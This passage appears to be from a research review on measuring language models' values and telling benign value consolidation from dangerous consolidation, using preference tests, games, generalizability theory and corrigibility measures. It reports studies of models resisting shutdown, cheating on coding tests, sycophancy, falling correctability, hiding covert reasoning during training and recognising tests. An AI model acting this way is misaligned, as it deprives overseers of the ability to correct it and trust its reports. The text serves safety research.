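The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, although it did choose an option in the concrete cases. The way people ask therefore affects whether there is a stated preference to compare. *Mind the Gap* (2026) studies how the method of asking affects this deviation.

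The deviation score's main weakness is that the general question and the cases don't always concern the same thing. One general question was whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. In the matching cases, the model had to choose a partner as "Peter" or as "Kate". The question therefore measured a belief about people, while the cases measured a character's choice, which may not be the model's own. The score also compares overall rates, not individual choices. A model that endorsed each principle half the time and followed each one half the time would have a perfect deviation of 0, even if its general answers didn't predict its choices.

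The same example shows why a model's own explanation is a poor guide to its values. As Peter, GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner, but as Kate, whose looks and income matched Peter's, it chose the richer one. When the researchers asked it to justify Kate's choice, its answer cited compatibility and never mentioned her sex, the detail that had changed.

### Value rankings and risky choices

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, tested whether a model's values could give early warning of dangerous behaviour. They drew up 16 values from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write dilemmas for an AI system. In one, the system finds that another AI has been faking test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping dying patients. Their method, LitmusValues, counted each choice a model made across 3,000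 dilemmas as a win for the values behind the chosen action, and used the wins to give every value an Elo rating.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also asked directly which of two values mattered more. The correlations between these stated rankings and the rankings from the dilemmas were −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only 16 values, neither is clearly different from zero, so this isn't good evidence that the models did the opposite of what they had stated. But the stated rankings would not have helped predict the choices. For example, both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in the dilemmas.

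This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, since someone can consider privacy less important than honesty in general and still refuse to read a stranger's medical records. Unlike the general question, the dilemmas specify how much of each value is at stake, and the researchers had included privacy violations among the risks the dilemmas were meant to expose. The dilemmas are also a kind of questionnaire, because nobody's records or trials depend on the choices.

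The rankings from the dilemmas were fairly stable. Agreement across five settings, such as healthcare and education, was 0.762 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 0.550 for its stated ranking across five wordings. For GPT-4o, the figures were closer, at 0.692 and 0.629. More reasoning made little difference to the rankings, and neither did model size in most families.

One result does resemble consolidation. Chiu and colleagues ranked the values twice, once for consequences that affect people and once for consequences that affect other AI systems. The two rankings were more alike in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.85 between similarity and capability. But this result comes from only ten models, and capability was measured by how highly users rated the models in head-to-head comparisons. If more capable models also choose more consistently, their rankings contain less noise and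 would agree better even if the underlying values were no more unified.

To connect values with risk, the researchers compared how often risky behaviours occurred in choices that served a given value and in choices that did not. Power-seeking was 78% less common in choices that served truthfulness (a relative risk of 0.22) and 2.89 times as common in choices that served creativity. These figures are partly circular, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the same actions for both values and risks. It is unlikely to label an action as both truthful and deceptive, whatever the tested model is like.

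HarmBench provides a more independent test, because it measures how well models resist attempts to get harmful help, such as help with cybercrime or biological weapons. Across 28 models, those that ranked privacy, truthfulness and respect higher did better on HarmBench (correlations of 0.51, 0.43 and 0.40), while those that ranked sustainability, learning and care higher did worse (−0.55, −0.49 and −0.48).

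The correlations are moderate, and the strongest would account for only about 30% of the variation in the models' ranks. They may also have little to do with values guiding behaviour. Many of the 28 models come from the same developers, and a developer that trains its models hard on safety could raise both their HarmBench scores and their respect for privacy. There is no obvious reason why caring about sustainability would make a model more likely to help a criminal. To show that the rankings add information, researchers would have to use them to predict differences between models from the same developer, or check whether a change in one model's ranking comes before a change in its behaviour.

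### Questionnaires and games

A model's choice in a game changes the payoffs, whereas its choice in a dilemma about sick children has no effect on what happens next. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared three open-weight models' choices in games with their answers to 15 tests of preference, most of them established in economics and psychology. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

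The model played each game for one to five rounds with a scripted partner whose rule it knew. In the public goods game, the model got ten tokens a round and decided how many to contribute. Each contributed token returned less than one token to the giver but more than one to the two players together. One of the other games involved preventing a shared loss, and the other involved using a shared resource without exhausting it. In all three, choices could also help or harm an environment that had no effect on anyone's earnings.

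The researchers described preferences in the tests and the games with one formula, given here in simpler notation:

utility = *m* × [(1 − *a*) × own payoff + *a* × partner's payoff] − *q* × payoff gap + *e* × environmental outcome

Here *m*, *q* and *e* are the weights on money, inequality and the environment, and *a* is altruism. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.6 to the giver and 0.8 to the partner, so the giver loses 0.4, and nothing else is at stake. If *a* is 0.5, the gain from contributing is 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the model should contribute. If *a* is 0, contributing is a loss of 0.4, so the model should keep the token.

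Without a persona, all three models valued their own and their partner's payoffs about equally in the preference tests, so *a* was around 0.5, but in every game *a* was close to zero. They also put less weight on the environment in the games than in the tests. When persona descriptions specified what to value, the models broadly followed them in both settings.

A model might look selfish in a game because it plans badly rather than because its preferences are selfish. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated each model's planning, tendency to repeat moves, and random errors along with its preferences. They also examined the last round separately, since there are no later rounds to plan for. In all three games, every model still earned more for itself than its test answers predicted.

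The games seem to measure something stable, because the researchers report that a model of preferences and habits fitted to one game helps predict choices in the others. Preference tests alone would not have shown this. The AI models share when asked to divide money but look after themselves when playing, which looks more like what Kokotajlo calls an if-else compromise than a weighted one.

The main weakness is that a model may try to earn points because it has learned from human writing that players normally do, and thinks the rules require it. An *a* of zero would then reflect how the model understood the task rather than how little it cares about others. The tokens are also worth nothing outside the game, and the partner is a script. Researchers could test whether the game setting affects the result by keeping the payoffs the same and presenting the choice as ordinary work, such as dividing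 computing time between two projects.

### What a predictive test needs

Hua and colleagues tested their rankings on requests they had set aside, but the same process had produced all the requests. A stricter test would use situations of a different kind. Researchers could measure a model's values in the advice it gives users, then write down how they expect it to act as a coding agent before giving it coding work. Some of the tasks should be unlike anything in its usual training, because on familiar tasks the model may only repeat habits it learned there.

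The choice should also have consequences within the task. Suppose an agent finds that its program fails a test. If it reports the failure, it has to redo a long piece of work with a limited budget and may not finish. If it deletes the test, the task ends and counts as a success. The instructions should not present this as a conflict between honesty and success, because part of having a value is noticing when it applies. The researchers would then see whether a model that ranks honesty first in a questionnaire still reports the failure when doing so could keep it from finishing the task.

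Predictions based on measured values have to beat a baseline that ignores values. If agents report a failure in 80% of cases, always predicting a report will be right 80% of the time, so predictions from value scores that are right 82% of the time add very little. Other baselines could use the wording of the task, the model's developer, or the model's overall refusal rate. Researchers could also predict each model's actions from a different model's values. If those predictions were just as accurate, the scores would reflect how language models generally behave rather than the values of the particular model.

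A test like this could also measure consolidation. Researchers would predict the same actions twice, once from a model's full list of narrow values and once from two or three broad ones. If the model's values were consolidating, the broad values would come closer to predicting its actions as accurately as the full list with each new version, even in situations where earlier versions had acted on narrower values.

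## Telling a benign trend from a dangerous one

Suppose a developer finds that each new version of a model has values that are more consistent across contexts than the last. The model may understand the questions better, or a harmful value may be replacing many harmless ones. To tell which, the developer needs a test precise enough to compare consecutive versions, and other measures that would give different results if the trend were harmful.

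### Calibrating the comparison

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, first measures the noise in a test of model behaviour by having the same model answer every question twice. Since the model hasn't changed, any difference between the two sets of answers is noise. Kaplan then trains copies of the model on medical advice, a known share of which is subtly harmful, and measures how large a change the test detects.

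One test of self-interest uses 30 questions, each in six wordings, to measure whether a model takes options that would give it more resources or access than its task needs. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 3 percentage points when Qwen3.5-9B gave the same answer almost every time, but the change had to be about 6.5 to 11 points when a model's answers varied more. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. In a preliminary run, the overall score for seven kinds of behaviour stayed level even though two of them had clearly shifted, so a developer who tracks only an average could miss a change in one value.

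### Splitting the variation

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, separates the sources of variation in a set of scores. Exam boards can use it to find out how much of the spread in essay marks comes from the examiners and how much from the writing. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to human and AI markers of a Chinese-language exam.

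The calibration and the theory are published methods. Using them together to track value conflicts across successive versions of one model is a proposal, and the numbers in the examples below are invented.

Researchers would write several dozen questions (called items) in which honesty conflicts with some other value. They would ask each one in many contexts, with repeats, and score how often the model chooses honesty. A table with two questions and two contexts is enough to show how the split works:

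| Question | As the Assistant | As a counsellor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a writer that the novel is bad | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Admit an earlier mistake | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The average for the novel is 0.1 below the overall average of 0.6, which is the item effect. The counsellor's average is also 0.1 below it, which is the context effect. With only these two effects, the counsellor would be honest about the novel at a rate of 0.4. The actual rate is 0.3, and the remaining difference of 0.1 is the item-by-context effect, which arises because the counselling role lowers honesty about the novel but not about mistakes. Differences between repeats of the same question in the same context are noise.

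With more questions and contexts, researchers can estimate the variance from each source and divide it by the total. Suppose they get these shares for two versions of a model:

| Source | What it means | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Differences between questions that hold in every context | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Context | A shift towards or away from honesty on every question | 0.10 | 0.05 |
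| Item-by-context | A shift on some questions only | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noise | Differences between repeats | 0.25 | 0.15 |

In the newer version, the question itself accounts for 60% of the variation in the model's choices, up from 30%, so the choices depend much less on context.

Researchers should publish the variances as well as the shares. If the item variance is 0.06 in both versions and the remaining variance falls from 0.14 to 0.04, the item share doubles from 0.30 to 0.60 even though the differences between questions haven't grown. Part of that fall may happen because firmer choices are less noisy. A model that chooses honesty 95% of the time varies less between repeats than one that chooses it 60% of the time.

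The item share can also fall when values unify. If the model chose honesty on every question, the item variance would be zero. The questions should therefore include some where another value ought to outweigh honesty, such as whether to reveal a surprise party to the guest of honour.

The split also depends on assumptions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires every version of a prompt to measure the same thing, and holds the task, answer format and amount of reasoning constant across versions. A test of values has to change the task setting, since that is part of the context, but it should hold constant the facts that matter to the choice.

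### Why the number of contexts matters

The largest practical problem is that a model's measured preferences may change with the way researchers ask. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) used generalizability theory to estimate the size of this effect. It tested eight models on 15 outcomes, including shutdown, loss of memory and human oversight, in five question formats. These included forced choices, requests for an exchange rate, and scales on which a penalty rises until the model gives up a reward. The study found that 87.6% of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's changed with the format. The same calculation gave an average of 27.8% in simulated data with no effect of format.

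Two forced-choice formats correlated at 0.99 with each other, but forced choices correlated at only 0.01 with one of the cost scales and at −0.29 with the other. A developer who used one format for every version could therefore see a steady trend that another format wouldn't show.

The 87.6% figure warrants caution. It comes from five of the eight models, because the other three, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers. The average preferences of those five were also fairly similar, with correlations from 0.62 to 0.95, so there was little to distinguish them. Successive versions of one model might be just as similar.

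Repeating the questions helps less than asking them in new ways. Hung estimates that doubling the repeats from five to ten would raise the reliability of a model's profile from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the number of formats would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80, a conventional standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 formats. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports a similar result for measurements from models' internal activations: averaging over more prompts, but not more test items, can improve a comparison between models.

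Comparing only a few models also makes the estimates very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the theory to five models' results on safety benchmarks and got a reliability of 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by splitting the variation within each version separately. The precision then depends mainly on the number of questions and contexts, which are easier to add than newly trained models.

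The contexts should include realistic tasks as well as conversations. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make forced choices either with no task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of outcomes mostly held, but the exchange rates between them, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. The version without a task also moved all five models' country preferences towards the richer countries of the Global North, so it can't be treated as a neutral average of the others.

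Refusals can distort the split too. If a newer version refuses the hardest questions, the questions it still answers may be the ones where its preference is clear, which would raise the item share. Researchers should count refusals separately and compare versions on questions that both answered.

### Three explanations for one result

Better comprehension could double the item share in the invented example. The older version might have missed that the counselling client was asking the same thing as the other user, because the client took three paragraphs to mention the novel. A newer version that spots the question will give both the same answer, even if its commitment to honesty and kindness hasn't changed.

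Comprehension doesn't always have this effect. Trhlik and colleagues measured models' country preferences and found that they depended most on context in Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model tested, and least in Llama-3.1-8B. A more capable model may detect more details of its situation and respond to them. Its answers may also be less noisy, which would make real shifts easier to see.

Character training could also double the item share, as could any training that rewards agreement between answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) took open models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave and applied seven methods of making a model agree with itself. The training generally reduced broad misalignment and cheating on tasks but made sycophancy worse, with only 12% to 42% of runs reducing it, depending on the method. Africa and Mani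 argue that this kind of training suppresses bad behaviour that is easy to disrupt and reinforces bad behaviour that is already stable.

Consolidation, the third explanation, would give the same four shares. A developer can partly distinguish the three explanations by asking the model to state the conflict before it chooses, which tests comprehension, and by including topics not covered in training. But even a perfect test for consolidation wouldn't show whether the unified value is harmful.

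### How little a rise in consistency proves

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after a new result:

P(harmful | result) = P(result | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(result)

Suppose a developer starts with a 10% probability that harmful consolidation is under way. If it is, consistency will rise with 90% probability. But training and better comprehension often raise consistency anyway, so the probability of a rise is 70% even without harmful consolidation. Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 would involve harmful consolidation, and 90 of those would show a rise. Of the other 900, 630 would also show a rise. So after seeing a rise, the developer should put the probability of harmful consolidation at 90/720, or 12.5%.

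That is barely more than the 10% the developer started with, because the result is nearly as likely when nothing is wrong. A result that seldom occurs without harmful consolidation would be more useful. Suppose the probability that several measures change together is 0.5 under harmful consolidation and 0.05 otherwise. This pattern would then appear in 50 of the 100 harmful cases and 45 of the 900 others, so seeing it would raise the probability of harmful consolidation to 50/95, or about 53%.

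Not seeing the joint pattern is only mildly reassuring. It would be missing from 50 of the harmful cases and 855 of the others, so the probability that a case is harmful would fall from 10% to about 5.5%.

The result depends heavily on how likely the pattern is in harmless models. If that probability were 0.2 instead of 0.05, seeing the pattern would raise the 10% to only about 22%. Treating each measure as separate evidence and multiplying the results would also be a mistake, because one harmless cause can move several measures. For example, a model that understands questions better may be both easier to predict and more likely to act on its stated values.

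Researchers could estimate these probabilities by building test models, as Kaplan did with harmful advice. They would train some models towards a single harmful value, others towards a good one, and others only to understand questions better, then count how often each kind shows the joint pattern. Africa and Mani tested 108 deliberately misaligned models, so a study of that size is possible. But a value that researchers train in on purpose might not look like one that forms by itself.

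### The joint pattern

Five changes, together with rising agreement across contexts, would make up the joint pattern:

- Fewer values explain more choices. If researchers need 12 values to predict the older version's choices well and only three for the newer one's, the values may have merged.
- A value's scope widens. Researchers raise the stakes for one value in many kinds of task and count the tasks in which this changes the model's choice. Influence over users might affect only sales conversations in one version, but also medical advice and coding in the next.
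- A value persists against legitimate instructions. Someone with the authority to do so tells the model to set the value aside for a task, and researchers record how often it still acts on it.
- The link to action gets stronger, so that measured values predict what the model does when the choice has consequences.
- Correctability falls, so that the model is less willing to let people change its values or overrule it.

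The word "legitimate" matters because a model that ignores an order to deceive a patient is behaving well. Kaplan's useful rule is that the setting has to establish a person's authority, for example through an operator's standing instructions, and a user's claim to have it isn't enough. Each test should also start in a new conversation so that the model can't copy its own earlier actions, as some of the trading agents that Menon and colleagues tested may have done.

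Most of these changes could also occur if an AI's values unified around benevolence. The changes that worry us more than the others are the AI holding to its values against legitimate instructions and becoming less correctable, because both make mistakes harder to fix.

### The reversal test and what it measures

Mazeika and colleagues proposed one measure of correctability in *Utility Engineering*. It builds on the scores that they fitted to each model's forced choices, and has four steps:

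1. Take two outcomes and note which one the model prefers.
2. Describe a future in which the model's preference between them has reversed.
3. Have the model compare such futures with ordinary outcomes, and fit scores to all of them.
4. Calculate the correlation between each reversal's severity and its score. Severity is the difference between the scores of the two original outcomes.

Suppose a model gives a fall in global poverty a score of 1.2, a kayak 0.2 and a horse −0.3. The three possible reversals might then score as follows:

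| Reversal | Severity | Score of that future |
|---|---|---|
| Comes to prefer a horse to a kayak | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Comes to prefer a kayak to less poverty | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Comes to prefer a horse to less poverty | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The correlation between severity and score is −0.5, so this model tends to dislike larger changes to its values more. The researchers call this correlation the corrigibility score and found that it falls as models get larger, which means larger models were less favourable to changes in their strongest preferences.

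They also write that this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes. The model only compares descriptions of futures, and has no chance to prevent a change or to accept or refuse a correction. A person might hate the thought of losing their concern for the poor and still do nothing to stop a doctor from giving them a treatment that would remove it.

The test also doesn't separate dislike of change from dislike of a bad result. Coming to prefer a kayak to less poverty would make a model worse, so a model with good values should dislike that change. The description also leaves out who makes the change and why. Noise could explain part of the trend too, because it pulls correlations towards zero. If small and large models disliked severe reversals equally, the large ones would still get lower scores if their answers were less noisy.

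A better version would vary who makes the change and whether it is an improvement. In one future, the developer corrects a mistake in the model's values through its normal process. In another, someone who has stolen the model makes the same change. A correctable model should accept the developer's correction and may object to the thief's. If newer models increasingly object to both, that would be stronger evidence of falling correctability.

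Kaplan asks about oversight more directly, with 30 questions on whether a model would accept its operator stopping or modifying it. Only full, unconditional acceptance counts as aligned. Before any harmful training, Qwen3.5-9B gave the aligned answer 91% of the time with reasoning on. Answers about oversight may also be easier to measure than most. In Hung's study, human oversight was the only one of the 15 outcomes with reliability above 0.80 (0.894), although all five formats relied on models' stated answers.

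Testing for actual resistance requires an agent that is working on a task. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown evaluation. It cites Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who reported that incomplete tasks cause some leading models to resist shutdown. This evidence of resistance comes from tests of working agents, not from the reversal test.

A strong goal doesn't have to make a model hard to correct. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify a goal so that an agent pursues it without acting to avoid shutdown or updates. In one experiment, three language models had to write code that passed a series of tests. When their prompt gave them the modified goal, they didn't try to avoid being shut down for cheating, but they still cheated on the tests 92.2% of the time, about as often as with the original goal (91.7%). The experiment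 relied on prompts, so it doesn't show that training could make a model accept correction as reliably.

### Benign, dangerous and ambiguous patterns

| Pattern | What the measures would show | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Better comprehension | Agreement rises, but the model's choices depend on as many values as before and it remains correctable | Benign |
| Good values that fit the situation | Agreement is moderate, and relevant facts explain the differences | Benign |
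| Unified good values, correctable | Agreement and scope rise, fewer values predict more actions, and the model accepts legitimate changes | Benign |
| Unified harmful value | Agreement, scope and the link to action rise, while the model overrides legitimate instructions and correctability falls | Dangerous |
| Fragmented harmful values | Agreement is low, and harm appears only in certain contexts | Dangerous |
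| Unified good values, not correctable | The same as for a unified harmful value, except that the value itself seems good | Ambiguous |
| Agreement in answers only | Agreement rises, but the answers don't predict actions | Ambiguous |

A model whose values vary across contexts can still have harmful values in some of them. For example, it might be honest with nearly everyone but manipulate lonely users late in long conversations. This would hurt people even though no broad value has consolidated, and an average over contexts would make the problem look small. The developer should therefore look for the worst contexts as well as track the trend in consistency.

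A model that has good values but can't be corrected is a risk because its values were judged good on limited evidence. If the model's unifying value is slightly wrong, the error will affect everything the model does. A developer might still accept a model that resists changes to a few narrow principles, such as never helping to build a biological weapon. A model that resisted changes to all its values would be riskier.

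A unified value can also look better than it is. Kokotajlo describes a company that justifies every major decision by its humanitarian mission. It avoids anything that blatantly conflicts with the mission, but where the mission leaves room for argument, it chooses whatever makes the most money. If researchers asked only questions with an obvious humanitarian answer, the company would seem to be guided by its mission. To detect the profit motive, they would have to use cases in which several options fit the mission but differ in profit.

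### Two ways the test can fail

A model with a single goal may behave differently across contexts because different behaviour serves that goal in each, so its values could become more unified while its measured consistency falls. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use.

Both problems make the joint pattern less likely to appear when harmful consolidation is real. If the pattern's probability fell from 0.5 to 0.2 when harmful consolidation is present, and stayed at 0.05 when it is absent, seeing the pattern would raise the earlier example's 10% probability of harmful consolidation to about 31% instead of 53%. Not seeing it would lower that 10% only to about 8.6%, so the pattern's absence would be very weak evidence against harmful consolidation.

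### How much warning is possible

If consolidation is gradual, a developer might notice it several versions before it becomes dangerous. To do so, the developer should compare each new version with an early one as well as the previous one. Suppose correctability falls by 2 percentage points with each version and the test can only detect changes of at least 6 points. Comparisons between neighbouring versions might never detect the decline, but a comparison with the first version would probably detect it after three more releases.

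A gradual change inside a model may appear abruptly in its behaviour, as it did in the copies of Qwen3.5-9B that Kaplan trained on harmful medical advice. The table shows how far their rate of aligned answers on self-interest changed, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
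| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model seemed unaffected until harmful advice made up 90% of the data, but with reasoning off, its self-interest rose steadily as the share of harmful advice grew. Even 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four-fifths of the change when harmful advice made up 75% of the data. A developer who tested only with reasoning on could have mistaken a gradual change for a sudden one and missed most of the warning.

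The improvement with reasoning may be real and not a disguise, since the reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers. Part of the improvement may be a ceiling effect, because with reasoning on, the copy trained on correct advice already gave the aligned answer about 97% of the time. Kaplan varied the amount of harmful data across separate copies instead of following one model over time, so the result is only an analogy for successive versions. But it is a good reason to test every version with reasoning both on and off.

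Other evidence on timing comes from emergent misalignment, in which harmful training in a narrow area makes a model misbehave more broadly. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks seven traits during training. In four of 24 dangerous training runs, the monitor raised the alarm before the misbehaviour appeared. In 16 it did so at the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), and in four it did so afterwards, so the median warning time was zero.

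A warning that arrives at the same checkpoint as the problem can still prevent harm if nobody has released that copy of the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved a checkpoint every five steps of a 40-step training run. On average, the models had completed 93% of their learning on the intended task before emergent misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping earlier would have avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Testing only the final model would not have shown that stopping earlier could work.

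Narrow behaviour may change slightly earlier than broad behaviour. In a training run described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the model's tendency to write insecure code rose above its starting level before other kinds of misbehaviour did. Researchers looking for consolidation could watch the narrow values that seem most likely to spread. But all these experiments used deliberately harmful data, and nobody knows whether the timing would be the same for values that unify by themselves.

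Internal measurements might give more warning than behaviour, but they need a baseline. In Kaplan's study, internal readings related to power-seeking rose steadily with the share of harmful advice in the training data. But training on correct advice alone also shifted the readings, without making the model behave worse, and that shift was about twice as large as the further shift from harmful advice. To know whether a change in the readings is a bad sign, a developer would need to compare the model with a matched copy given harmless training.

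Some changes may be visible only for part of training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites evidence that signs of a model covertly pursuing its own aims can increase during training and then disappear, if the model stops writing down its reasoning about those aims or learns to phrase it innocently. A test of the finished model would miss those signs. The paper suggests having outside evaluators examine models during training, before release and in use.

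In the hardest case, which Ngo raised in *Value systematization*, unfamiliar inputs cause a model to unify its values only after deployment. Tests before release can't detect this change because it hasn't happened yet. Monitoring after release might catch it, but only if it changes the model's behavior before the first serious harm.

A developer can prepare by testing each version in strange situations before release, and by saving real conversations and asking the standard questions in copies of them. If the new values last only as long as one conversation, ending it may be enough. If the model keeps memories or passes its conclusions to other agents, the change could spread before the next scheduled test. The developer would then have to stop or retrain a model already in use, which is harder if the model no longer accepts correction. The developer therefore has reason to delay a release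 if the model has become less correctable, even when every other measure looks harmless.
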